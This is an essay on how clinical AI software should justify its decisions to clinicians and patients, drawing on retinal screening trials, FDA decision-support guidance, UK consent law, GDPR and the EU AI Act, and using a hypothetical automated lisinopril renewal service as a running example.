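According to the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*, Melissa McCradden, who works on AI ethics, and the lawyer Ian Stedman argue that a good clinical decision advances the goals of care and is legally defensible. The clinician reaches it by weighing all the evidence she has in light of the patient's situation and wishes, so she will rarely rely on the software's prediction alone. McCradden and Stedman therefore think it is a mistake, at present, to require an explanation of every prediction. They also warn that explanations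 might lead clinicians to make worse decisions when the software is wrong.

These replies show that a clinician may sometimes use an unexplained output. But like US guidance on independent review, they depend on a clinician examining the case, and no clinician does so before the lisinopril service acts. The review concludes that concerns about fundamental rights and fair procedure are compelling reasons to rule out black boxes that decide alone. Taken literally, that conclusion may go too far, because there is a good case for letting one autonomous system work while giving almost no reasons.

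### A screening test with two answers

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, which is called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that did not need a clinician to interpret the image as well. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph each eye twice and send the pictures to the software. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, if the pictures are good enough, the software reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

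The authorisation rested largely on a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. Professional photographers then used another camera to take wider, three-dimensional images and scans of each patient's retina. Three expert readers at a separate centre graded the professional photographs without seeing the software's results, and the majority grade counted as the correct answer.

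The researchers could compare the two for 819 people:

| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software: refer | 173 | 65 |
| Software: rescreen | 25 | 556 |

The software caught 173 of the 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 people without it, a specificity of 89.5%. Part-way through, the researchers began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find more cases. Their statistical model, which corrected the specificity for this change, gave a final sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the formal test of success only required ruling out values below 75% and 77.5%. Another 40 people had no grade from the expert readers. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

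The company that made the software paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the company until the end. The trial also shows why testing under working conditions matters. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, about ten points higher than in the trial. The software's sensitivity in the trial was still higher than that of eye doctors who examined patients directly, which was 33%, 34% and 73% in three earlier studies.

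### Why the screening test needed so little rationale

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, bases its argument on the consequences of a mistake. If the software wrongly refers someone, that person has an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. If it misses a case, the disease usually progresses slowly enough for a later screening to catch it. The FDA required evidence of accuracy, staff training, warnings on the label and a plan for handling changes to the software, but it did not require the software to give reasons for individual results.

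A reason would also have added little. A "refer" result already identifies the suspected disease, and the specialist can examine the eye without knowing what the software detected. Experts can check the software's answer, and few patients have values that would make an eye examination the wrong next step. Treatment decisions come later, when the patient can discuss them with the specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" here means that no physician reviews the images on the spot, not that the software makes the final diagnosis.

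The argument about missed cases is weaker than it looks because it assumes that patients come back. Abràmoff and colleagues themselves report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If a patient is told "rescreen in 12 months" and never returns, a missed case may go untreated until it affects their sight.

IDx-DR is also not a pure example of trusting a black box. It has separate detectors for the signs that specialists look for, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings. The company had to describe to the FDA how its algorithms worked, although patients and their doctors received only the result.

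### How the system did elsewhere

Later results varied with the setting and the standard of comparison. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a Dutch study in which the system's sensitivity was 91% when specialists graded retinopathy on one scale and 68% when they used another. The negative results in *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* were more encouraging. The software found no retinopathy in 795 of the 1,350 patients screened, and two retinal specialists agreed in every case. It could not grade the images of another 209 patients.

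In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026), Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues tested the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. They did not dilate pupils or retake rejected photographs, though the American trial had allowed both. Staff could not obtain images from 10.5% of patients, and the software could not grade another 26.1%. The patients it could not grade were 61 years old on average, while those it graded were 46. In this study the software sorted patients into four grades of severity. Among the patients it graded, it rated the disease as more severe than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41.0% and as less severe in 4.8%. Most of the errors were in the safer direction, but they would send many people to a specialist unnecessarily.

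Explaining individual grades would not have helped the patients whose images the software rejected, because they needed better photographs. The software does give a useful reason for rejecting a set of images. It identifies whether the problem is the area photographed or the quality of the picture, so the operator knows what to change. Practice also helped. In the German study, one trainee's share of ungradable images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth.

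Good results on one disease also do not guarantee good results on another, even in the same photograph. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested a different system in India. The system caught 78.9% of retinopathy that needed referral but only 26.5% of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

### Why the argument is weaker for the lisinopril renewal

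Like a retinal referral, the system's refusal sends the man to a clinician. But an eye specialist who sees "refer" knows what to look for, while a clinician who sees "withheld" would have to work through the record to find out whether the reason was high potassium, a missing blood test, a drug interaction or a late request. A wrong refusal can also leave the man without his blood pressure tablets, whereas a wrong retinal referral leads to little more than an unnecessary appointment.

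Approvals are more worrying. Retinopathy usually takes years to threaten sight, but a potassium level of 6.2 can become dangerous much sooner, and the woman whose lisinopril the service renewed has no follow-up visit where someone would notice the problem. Her safety depends on whether the service used a recent, correct result. The retinal software checks the quality of photographs that staff have just taken before examining them, but a renewal service may rely on a months-old blood test and an outdated drug list.

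It is also hard to say what a correct decision would be. Expert readers can grade a retina on an established scale, but clinicians can reasonably differ over which drug to stop at a reading of 5.8. If a trial measured how often the service agreed with doctors, the result would depend partly on which doctors the researchers asked.

A high score could also hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose 100 of 10,000 renewal requests come from patients whose potassium is dangerously high. A service that approved every request could advertise 99% accuracy despite missing all 100 patients. Reporting sensitivity separately would reveal this.

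A better trial would randomly assign patients to the service or to ordinary renewals, then count hospital admissions for high potassium and days without tablets. Good results would be a strong reason to introduce the service. But the clinician who picks up the man's referral still could not learn from them whether to repeat his blood test or change his drugs.

### Where validation is enough

Validation can replace case-by-case reasons when software answers a narrow factual question that experts can check, the patients and equipment are like those in the validation study, and mistakes are likely to be noticed before they do serious harm. Retinal screening meets these conditions where clinics take good photographs and patients return for their next test. Automated insulin dosing nearly meets them. A wrong dose is more dangerous than a screening error, but a glucose sensor can reveal it quickly.

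Validation is not enough for choosing between treatments that suit different patients, or for dividing scarce care among them, because each decision depends partly on a judgement about what matters. It is also not enough when software starts, continues or withholds a drug by itself and nothing would promptly reveal a mistake. Tests could establish that the lisinopril service reads potassium results correctly and applies its limit every time. Each refusal or renewal should still come with the result it relied on and the date of the blood test, so that a patient or pharmacist who knows of a newer result can object.

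## What clinicians and patients each need from a rationale

A patient or pharmacist who has the blood result and its date can object to a refusal. But those two facts are not enough for the clinician to judge whether the service's rule suits this patient, or for the patient to know his choices. The clinician has to check the recommendation against what she knows about medicine and the patient, and the patient has to decide whether to accept it. American device regulators have described clinicians' needs in the most detail. Patients' claims to a rationale rest on medical ethics, the law of consent and, in Europe, data protection law.

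### How software escapes device regulation

In December 2016, the US Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. In its guidance of 29 January 2026, the FDA explains how it interprets the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as clinical guidelines or the test results in a patient's record.
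3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that meets all four conditions is not a device, so its maker can sell it without FDA clearance or approval. The health secretary can bring a product back under regulation by issuing an order finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Otherwise, the product may reach hospitals before any regulator has examined its accuracy, and the clinician's own check becomes one of the patient's main protections.

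The lisinopril service as a whole would not qualify, because it gives its answer to a patient and acts before a clinician has seen the case. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, although under other policies it does not enforce the rules against some low-risk products. A tool that only warned clinicians about the man's potassium could qualify, because a potassium result in a patient's record counts as medical information. Software that calculates the result from the laboratory instrument's signal is a device. The note that the service sends with its referral resembles a warning to clinicians, so the independent-review criterion is a good test of it.

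### What the clinician should be able to check

The FDA recommends providing four kinds of information to meet the independent-review criterion. A developer may use another approach if it also lets the clinician review the basis for the recommendation.

Developers should state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. If the lisinopril service is meant for adults on a stable dose, a clinician who sees that the man started the drug two weeks ago knows to give its output less weight.

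They should also identify the inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. A clinician who learns that the service reads only the clinic's own prescriptions will know to ask the man about potassium supplements and salt substitutes, which he could have bought in a shop.

The plain-language account of the method states the general approach, such as a panel of experts, a statistical model or machine learning. It describes the data so that the clinician can judge whether they represent her patients and whether the developers tested the software on separate cases. It also gives the results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients in whom the software's performance is untested or varies widely. The FDA expects this account even if the software is complex or its workings are a trade secret.

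All of this is the same for every patient, so it can go in the product's labelling. The remaining item, which has to appear with each recommendation, is the relevant facts about the patient and anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the data. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's results to a guideline's criteria.

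Two nearly identical examples from the agency show how these details can determine whether software meets the criterion. In each, software searches a database of clinical studies and gives the clinician a ranked list of drugs or other treatments. The cancer version meets the criterion. It provides the full study reports with a summary of each study's strength, explains the ranking, identifies the studies that best match the patient and lists the warnings on each drug's label. The depression version identifies its inputs as clearly, but it leaves out the full reports, the best-matching studies and the warnings, so it fails the criterion and remains a device.

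In another failing example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests what to do after a mammogram. The labelling describes the product's purpose, users and outputs, and the clinician has enough time to think. However, she cannot find out which information the software took from the record, how independent the validation cases were of the training cases, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

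That last failing matters for the dispute about explanation and justification, because even a sound medical argument for an extra ultrasound scan would not identify those variables. The FDA's approach therefore calls for some explanation as well as a justification, but not for a full account of the software's inner workings. The guidance is not legally binding.

Language models make this criterion harder to apply. At a public meeting in March 2026, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a product using a language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. He did not say how a developer could show that the variables a model names are the ones that influenced it. He also said that the agency may ask for usability testing but has no specific advice on what kind. A product can therefore qualify because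 clinicians are able to review its recommendations, whether or not they do.

### Why urgent software fails the test

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the independent-review criterion, however good its rationale. A clinician who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, because she cannot adequately consider other information. She would therefore rely mainly on the software.

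The same calculation can therefore be subject to enforcement in one use and not in another. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. A tool that suggests a course of care for chronic back pain can also avoid it, while one for back pain after an accident cannot. Alarms for stroke and sepsis also remain devices.

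A doctor who studied the product's labelling months ago can reasonably rely on what she learned about the method and the validation studies, which do not change from case to case. A few seconds is less likely to be enough to check the patient's own data, because a wrong drug list or a spoiled blood sample takes time to discover.

A hospital may still be able to use software that fails the criterion, but the software remains subject to device regulation, under which the FDA can require evidence of safety and effectiveness. This division is sensible because validation matters most when nobody has time to check the reasons. The clinician has time to read the referral for the man whose potassium is 5.8, because the repeat test is due within three days. The service would probably fail the criterion if it sent an alert about a potassium level of 6.8 and called for immediate treatment.

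The boundary is still vague because the FDA has not defined "time-critical". At the March meeting, the FDA official said that a warning about harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The earlier guidance, from September 2022, also excluded urgent software, but under the criterion about recommendations. Critics objected that the statute contained no such limit. The FDA moved the exclusion to the independent-review criterion, where the agency has a clearer argument for it. The law firm Covington concludes that the overall approach remains the same.

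A bigger change concerns software that recommends only one option. In 2022, the FDA expected a list of options, which was awkward when only one made medical sense. It still holds that a single specific recommendation fails the criterion about recommendations, but it now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington points out that the agency has not explained how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate. The change also makes the rationale more important, because a clinician who sees only "stop lisinopril", without a list of alternatives, has to think of stopping the spironolactone herself.

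The agency also put more emphasis on usability, advising developers to show the information that matters most to the decision first and make further detail available. This raises the question of how much to show to whom. The kinds of information it recommends stayed largely the same. Covington notes that the guidance does not directly address AI, and mentions AI-generated prescription renewals among the products whose regulatory treatment remains uncertain.

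### A disclosure rule in its last weeks

A separate US rule has required some of the same information from companies that sell certified health-record software. Doctors and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so the rule reached much of American medicine. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these companies had until the end of 2024 to supply "source attributes" for decision support tools. The attributes included who developed and funded a tool, when it was last revised, and what it should and should not be used for. For predictive tools, they also covered the training and test data. Users had to be able to open a plain-language description within the record system.

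On 28 October 2026, the federal office responsible for health-record standards published a rule that removes this requirement, along with a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and some of its changes follow on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) says the removal covers tools based on published evidence as well as predictive ones.

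The office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Hospitals also use such descriptions when they choose or audit a product, though few clinicians may open them during a consultation. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the office to keep the requirement. The office made its proposal on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the compliance deadline, which left little time to demonstrate any benefit.

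Developers who want to stay outside device regulation still have a reason to provide this information, because the FDA's recommendations have not changed. Other developers may have duties under device rules, anti-discrimination law or their contracts with customers. Hospitals that want to know how a vendor trained its software will increasingly have to ask for that information in the contract.

### A treatment that the patient can see is right

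A clinician could have everything on the FDA's list and still recommend a treatment that her patient would reject if he understood it. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a medical decision must fit the patient's values and that the patient must be able to see that it does.

Their main example is Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live. She wants to live until her granddaughter is born in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, would choose chemotherapy. An algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than longer life, and Bob cannot tell her why. He knows that the algorithm is meant to maximize quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health, and that its recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgement. He therefore recommends palliative care.

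The argument that treatment must fit the patient's values starts from two equally ill patients, Hal and Sal. Chemotherapy would give each of them six more months but cause a great deal of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and has nothing in particular to wait for, but Sal's daughter is about to have a child. The same treatment could make Sal's life better and Hal's worse, so nobody can tell which treatment is best from the medical facts alone.

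Muralidharan and colleagues argue that the patient must also see how a treatment fits her values. They use the example of a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years, chooses a treatment without discussing it, and tells her to trust him. He is right about what she values, and she has good reason to believe him. They still find this objectionable because the decision about her body was hers to make. In their view, she needs more than good evidence that the treatment suits her. She needs an explanation that connects it to what she cares about, so that she can think it through herself.

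Bob cannot give Alice such an account. The algorithm may have recommended palliative care because it gives little weight to one family event. Or it may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause severe pain or would not keep her alive until the birth, and she might agree with a recommendation made for either of those reasons. If Bob follows the algorithm without knowing the reason, he may impose a choice that she would reject. If he ignores it, he may overlook something it detected.

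One proposed remedy is to enter the patient's preferences into the algorithm. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt this would be enough. A questionnaire covering every possible milestone would be impossibly long, and a patient's preferences can change overnight if, for example, her daughter learns she is pregnant. They would rather use Justifiable AI, in which a second model generates an argument for the recommendation. In Alice's case, the argument is that six more months are not worth a moderate loss in quality of life. Bob checks the medical claims, Alice replies that she wants exactly those six months, and they choose chemotherapy. The rationale helps her by revealing an assumption she can reject.

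This is a strong argument about choices like Alice's, but it is less convincing as a rule for every patient. Someone who tells her doctor "you decide" has also made a choice, and the doctor takes nothing from her by respecting it. In interviews reported in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, patients at risk of sudden cardiac death thought that doctors should judge whether the AI was reliable, and that patients could not or should not do this themselves. They wanted the doctor to be a sparring partner who would help them work out whether a treatment, such as an implanted defibrillator, fitted their lives.

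In the lisinopril case, the man's values have little bearing on whether someone should deal with his potassium, since hardly anyone would prefer a dangerous heart rhythm. His values matter more in choosing what to do next. He might prefer a blood test today to several days without tablets, or live so far from the clinic that a second visit is a serious burden.

### What informed consent adds

British law has required something similar since the Supreme Court decided *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to produce large babies. The risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth was about 9 to 10%. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought serious harm to the baby was unlikely and that women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did stick, and he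 was born with severe disabilities.

Before *Montgomery*, when a doctor had not disclosed a risk, courts asked whether a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. In *Montgomery*, the court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to ensure that the patient knows of any material risks in the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The duty has narrow exceptions, for instance if the information would seriously harm the patient's health, and a patient may choose not to hear about the risks. The court also warned doctors against bombarding patients with technical information.

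Like Muralidharan and colleagues, the standard holds that what matters depends on the patient's own situation. The risk of a slight tremor may be material to a violinist but trivial to someone else. But *Montgomery* requires less, because a doctor can satisfy it by explaining the risks and alternatives clearly, without showing why one option best fits the patient's values. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court also left doctors to decide, using their professional judgement, which alternatives are reasonable.

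*Montgomery* does not require a doctor to explain how she or her software arrived at a recommendation. A patient could plausibly argue that the software's poor record with people like him is a material risk, though the ruling did not address software. The facts material to the man with the high potassium are more familiar. He would want to know that his blood pressure may rise if he runs out of tablets, that the potassium result may be false, and that the clinician could give him a short supply or change the other drug.

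### European rights to the logic of a decision

European data protection law comes closer to a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, which the organisation may use in these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in either case.

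The right to reasons is mainly in Article 15, which lets people find out what an organisation does with their data. When the organisation makes decisions covered by Article 22, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences.

The EU Court of Justice clarified those words on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. Showing how far different data would have changed the result might satisfy this requirement. If a company claims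 that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

The word "actually" separates this ruling from the ethical argument about Alice. Muralidharan and colleagues hold that a sound argument for a recommendation can be enough, even if the algorithm never used it. Under the GDPR, an organisation that gave an argument the algorithm never used as its account of the logic would not meet its duty. The difference makes sense because Alice and Bob are still deciding what to do, whereas the phone customer has to challenge a decision that software has already made.

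The refusal of the lisinopril is more like the phone contract. A European patient could argue strongly that going without a prescribed drug affects him significantly, although the service could reply that it had only passed his request to a clinician. If the GDPR provisions apply, he could learn that the service compared his potassium with a limit of 5.5 and would not have withheld the drug for that reason at 5.5 or below. This kind of information may help people object. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which explanations alone did not lead people to question a decision process, and another in which people did challenge it after learning what would have changed the result.

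### How a signature can weaken the patient's claim

Suppose the clinic now asks a clinician to approve every refusal. The decision is no longer based solely on automated processing, so the man may lose his right to an account of the software's logic. Ankolekar describes this as the paradox of human oversight. If the clinician approves fifty refusals in five minutes without opening a record, the review gives the man almost nothing in exchange for that right.

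Two developments make this harder to exploit. In 2018, European data protection authorities advised that a decision still falls under Article 22 if its human review is only a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in the *SCHUFA* case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue by analogy that a software recommendation is an automated decision if his clinician nearly always follows it. That argument may not succeed in medicine, and a patient can rarely tell how carefully somebody reviewed his case.

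If the clinician really reviews it, the man loses much less. She can tell him why she agreed, and those are real reasons for the decision. He can still use Article 15 to get a copy of his data, including the potassium result. The most difficult cases are those in which she looked at the record but relied heavily on the software. As Ankolekar observes, her explanation may then repeat the software's conclusion rather than give an independent assessment.

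### Why the AI Act rarely fills the gap

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk AI system's output, so it still applies when a clinician signs off on the decision. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

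However, the right does not extend to most medical software. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III. The medical device laws are in Annex I. A cancer detection program can therefore be high-risk under the Act without giving the patient a right under Article 86. Ankolekar presents the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven recommendations but does not mention this limit.

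Annex III lists some systems used in healthcare, namely emergency triage systems, software that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance, and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A lawyer might argue that a publicly run renewal service falls under the last category, but a decision about one drug looks more like a decision about treatment than about eligibility. If the service only applies a potassium limit that its developers wrote by hand, it is arguably outside the Act altogether, because the Act, unlike the GDPR, covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

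Article 86 follows the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which a recent amendment left in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the same amendment postponed the main high-risk provisions to 2 December 2027. These include the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, so patients probably cannot use Article 86 before then. Systems already on the market by that date may remain exempt for longer, since the Act generally covers them only after a significant change in design. Those already on the market and intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

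For AI in medical devices, the high-risk duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. They include supplying information that helps the organisations using a system interpret its output. This may help clinicians give better reasons, but it does not entitle their patients to demand them under Article 86.

### The refusal written for each reader

The service could send the clinician this note with the referral:

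> We have withheld this patient's lisinopril renewal and need your decision. His potassium was 5.8 mmol/L on 3 November. This service does not renew ACE inhibitors when potassium is above 5.5, and that rule alone caused the refusal. He also takes spironolactone, which the rule does not take into account but which may be raising his potassium. We do not know whether the sample was faulty, what his current kidney function is, whether he has symptoms, what he eats, whether he uses supplements or salt substitutes, or how many tablets he has left. We have no repeat test on record. Options include a repeat test within three days, a change to either drug, and a short supply while you wait for the result. We have told the patient about these options and the possibility that the sample was faulty. This service is for routine renewals in adults. Its label gives the source and version of the potassium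 limit, the test results and the groups of patients in whom nobody has tested it.

It could send the man this message:

> We have not renewed your lisinopril. Your blood test on 3 November showed a potassium level of 5.8, and our software does not renew this medicine when the level is above 5.5. High potassium can disturb the heartbeat. The result could be wrong, because a problem with the sample can raise it, and we have no repeat test on record. A clinician will now decide what to do. You may need another blood test, a change to your lisinopril or spironolactone, or a short supply of tablets while you wait. Your blood pressure may rise without lisinopril, so ask a pharmacist today whether to keep taking the tablets you have. Please tell us how many tablets you have left, whether you have had a newer blood test, and whether it is hard for you to come in for one. Software made this decision,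 and you can reply to this message to object or ask for a person to review it. If you faint, feel very weak or notice an irregular heartbeat, get emergency help.

The clinician's note gives more detail about the evidence and the gaps in the record, because she has to judge whether the rule suits this patient. The message to the patient gives more detail about what to do today and how to object. It also includes questions about his preference and about facts the service lacks, such as how many tablets he has left.

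Both versions must give the same result, date and limit, and the same cause for the refusal. They could easily differ on the cause. Spironolactone is medically relevant, so a writer might tell the man that the service refused him because he takes both drugs. He could then stop the spironolactone on his own and expect a renewal, but the service would refuse again until a new test showed a lower potassium level.

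The versions must also agree on how certain the service is and which options are open. If only the clinician knows that the sample may be faulty, the man cannot ask for a repeat test before someone changes his medicines. If only she knows that a short supply is an option, she may rule it out without learning that he has two tablets left. Developers can make such differences less likely by producing both versions from one record of the decision, because a language model that wrote each version separately might produce two convincing accounts that conflict.

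## Choosing the level of detail

Developers who generate every version of a rationale from one record of the decision still have to choose how much of it each reader sees. MYCIN's builders first left that choice to physicians, who could add a number to the WHY command to combine several rules in one summary. Physicians seldom used the feature. Wallis and Shortliffe therefore had the program choose, as they describe in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, a chapter based on their 1982 paper. Their method is explicit enough to work through by hand.

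### A method based on complexity and importance

The method starts from a causal chain, a series of medical concepts in which each one causes the next. The developer gives every concept one score for complexity and another for importance. The scores are separate because a complex concept may or may not be important. Biochemical detail adds little to understanding most hormone disorders, but equally complex detail is essential to understanding glycogen storage diseases.

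The user gives his or her expertise as a number from 1 to 10. The program adds 2 to get the detail level and then builds the answer:

1. It shows the concepts at the two ends of the chain.
2. It shows every concept whose complexity lies between the expertise level and the detail level, inclusive.
3. It shows any other concept whose importance is at least 2 points above the user's expertise.
4. It closes the gaps. If A causes B, B causes C and B is hidden, it prints that A causes C.

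The lower limit hides steps that the user probably finds obvious, and the upper limit hides steps that are too technical. A user who asks for more detail raises the upper limit by another 2 points.

Wallis and Shortliffe's example is a simplified account of how overactive parathyroid glands (hyperparathyroidism) cause kidney stones. The glands indirectly stimulate osteoclasts, cells that break down bone. Calcium from the bone enters the blood and then the urine, where it forms stones.

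| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Range 3–5 | Range 3–7 | Range 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| Raised cyclic AMP, a chemical signal | 9 | 1 | hidden | hidden | shown |
| More active osteoclasts | 8 | 1 | hidden | hidden | shown |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | hidden | shown | shown |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | not asked |
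| High urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | hidden | shown | not asked |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | hidden | hidden | not asked |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | shown | shown | not asked |

A user with an expertise of 3 asks how hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones. The complexity range is 3 to 5, so the program answers that hyperparathyroidism causes high blood calcium, which causes stones. The stones have a complexity of 1 but appear because they end the chain. When the user asks for more detail, the range becomes 3 to 7, and the program adds bone breakdown and urinary calcium. The user then raises the expertise rating to 7 and asks only how hyperparathyroidism leads to bone breakdown. The range is now 7 to 9, so the answer includes cyclic AMP and the osteoclasts. Bone breakdown has a complexity of 6 but appears because it ends this shorter chain.

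The importance score doesn't change these three answers, but it matters for a user with an expertise of 6. The range of 6 to 8 would hide high blood calcium, which the program shows anyway because its importance of 8 is 2 points above the user's expertise. For a user with an expertise of 7, the program would leave high blood calcium out of its explanation of the stones.

Sometimes a complicated mechanism links two simple concepts. The developer can then give the link its own complexity score and a short written justification. The program prints the justification if the link is too complex for the user. If a chain branches, the program can leave out the branches unless the user wants that much detail.

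### The method applied to the lisinopril

Suppose someone asks how renewing the man's lisinopril could endanger his heart. The drug reduces the hormone angiotensin II, and this lowers aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete potassium. The scores in this table are invented.

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Patient, 2–4 | Patient, more detail, 2–6 | Clinician, 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
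| Taking lisinopril | 1 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| Less angiotensin II | 8 | 1 | hidden | hidden | shown |
| Less aldosterone | 7 | 2 | hidden | hidden | shown |
| Kidneys remove less potassium | 5 | 3 | hidden | shown | hidden |
| High blood potassium | 3 | 9 | shown | shown | shown |
| Altered electrical charge in heart cells | 7 | 2 | hidden | hidden | shown |
| Dangerous heart rhythm | 2 | 9 | shown | shown | shown |

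The man learns that lisinopril can raise potassium, which can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. If he asks for more, he also learns about his kidneys. Both answers suit him. The clinician gets a correct account of the hormones, but she isn't told that nobody has repeated the test, which is the fact she most needs. No setting will show her this, because the missing test is not a step in the chain. The method assumes that an expert who asks for reasons wants a deeper mechanism, which is more likely for a specialist exploring an unfamiliar disease than for a doctor deciding on a referral.

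Another part of the prototype comes closer to what she needs. When the program infers a cause from its effect, it also lists other possible causes of that effect. In Wallis and Shortliffe's example, a pigment in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The program explains this connection and adds that the mother's blood, released by an injury or an earlier test, could also account for the pigment. If a renewal service explained in this way why it had concluded that the man's potassium was high, it would have to mention that the sample might be faulty.

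The importance rule would need to change, however. It becomes harder to satisfy as expertise rises, and if importance scores stop at 10, it has no effect for users who rate themselves 9 or 10. This is reasonable for a physiological step, which an expert can fill in, but a clinician can't work out from expertise alone that a repeat test is missing. A developer should show such facts to everyone who has to act on them.

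### What fails when a language model writes the rationale

The method requires a true causal chain, scores set by hand, and users who can rate themselves. The first condition matters most. The program stores one chain and hides parts of it, so its short and long answers cannot contradict each other about the mechanism, whereas a language model's can. Asking the model to shorten its long answer makes a contradiction less likely but does not make the long answer true.

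Missing scores are a smaller problem. Wallis and Shortliffe wanted a program to infer them from context, and a language model can probably estimate which terms a reader will find hard. Self-rating was unreliable long before language models. A man who has taken lisinopril for ten years may call himself an expert on it without knowing that it affects potassium. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested rating users separately on each topic and correcting a rating when a user asked about something the program had assumed they knew, but they concentrated on the simpler version.

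### Estimating what the reader knows

A user model is a program's explicit set of assumptions about its user, such as what they know, want and prefer. Kass and Finin (1988) argued in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* that a program could build one by "eavesdropping" on the conversation, because asking people what they know takes time and their answers are often wrong.

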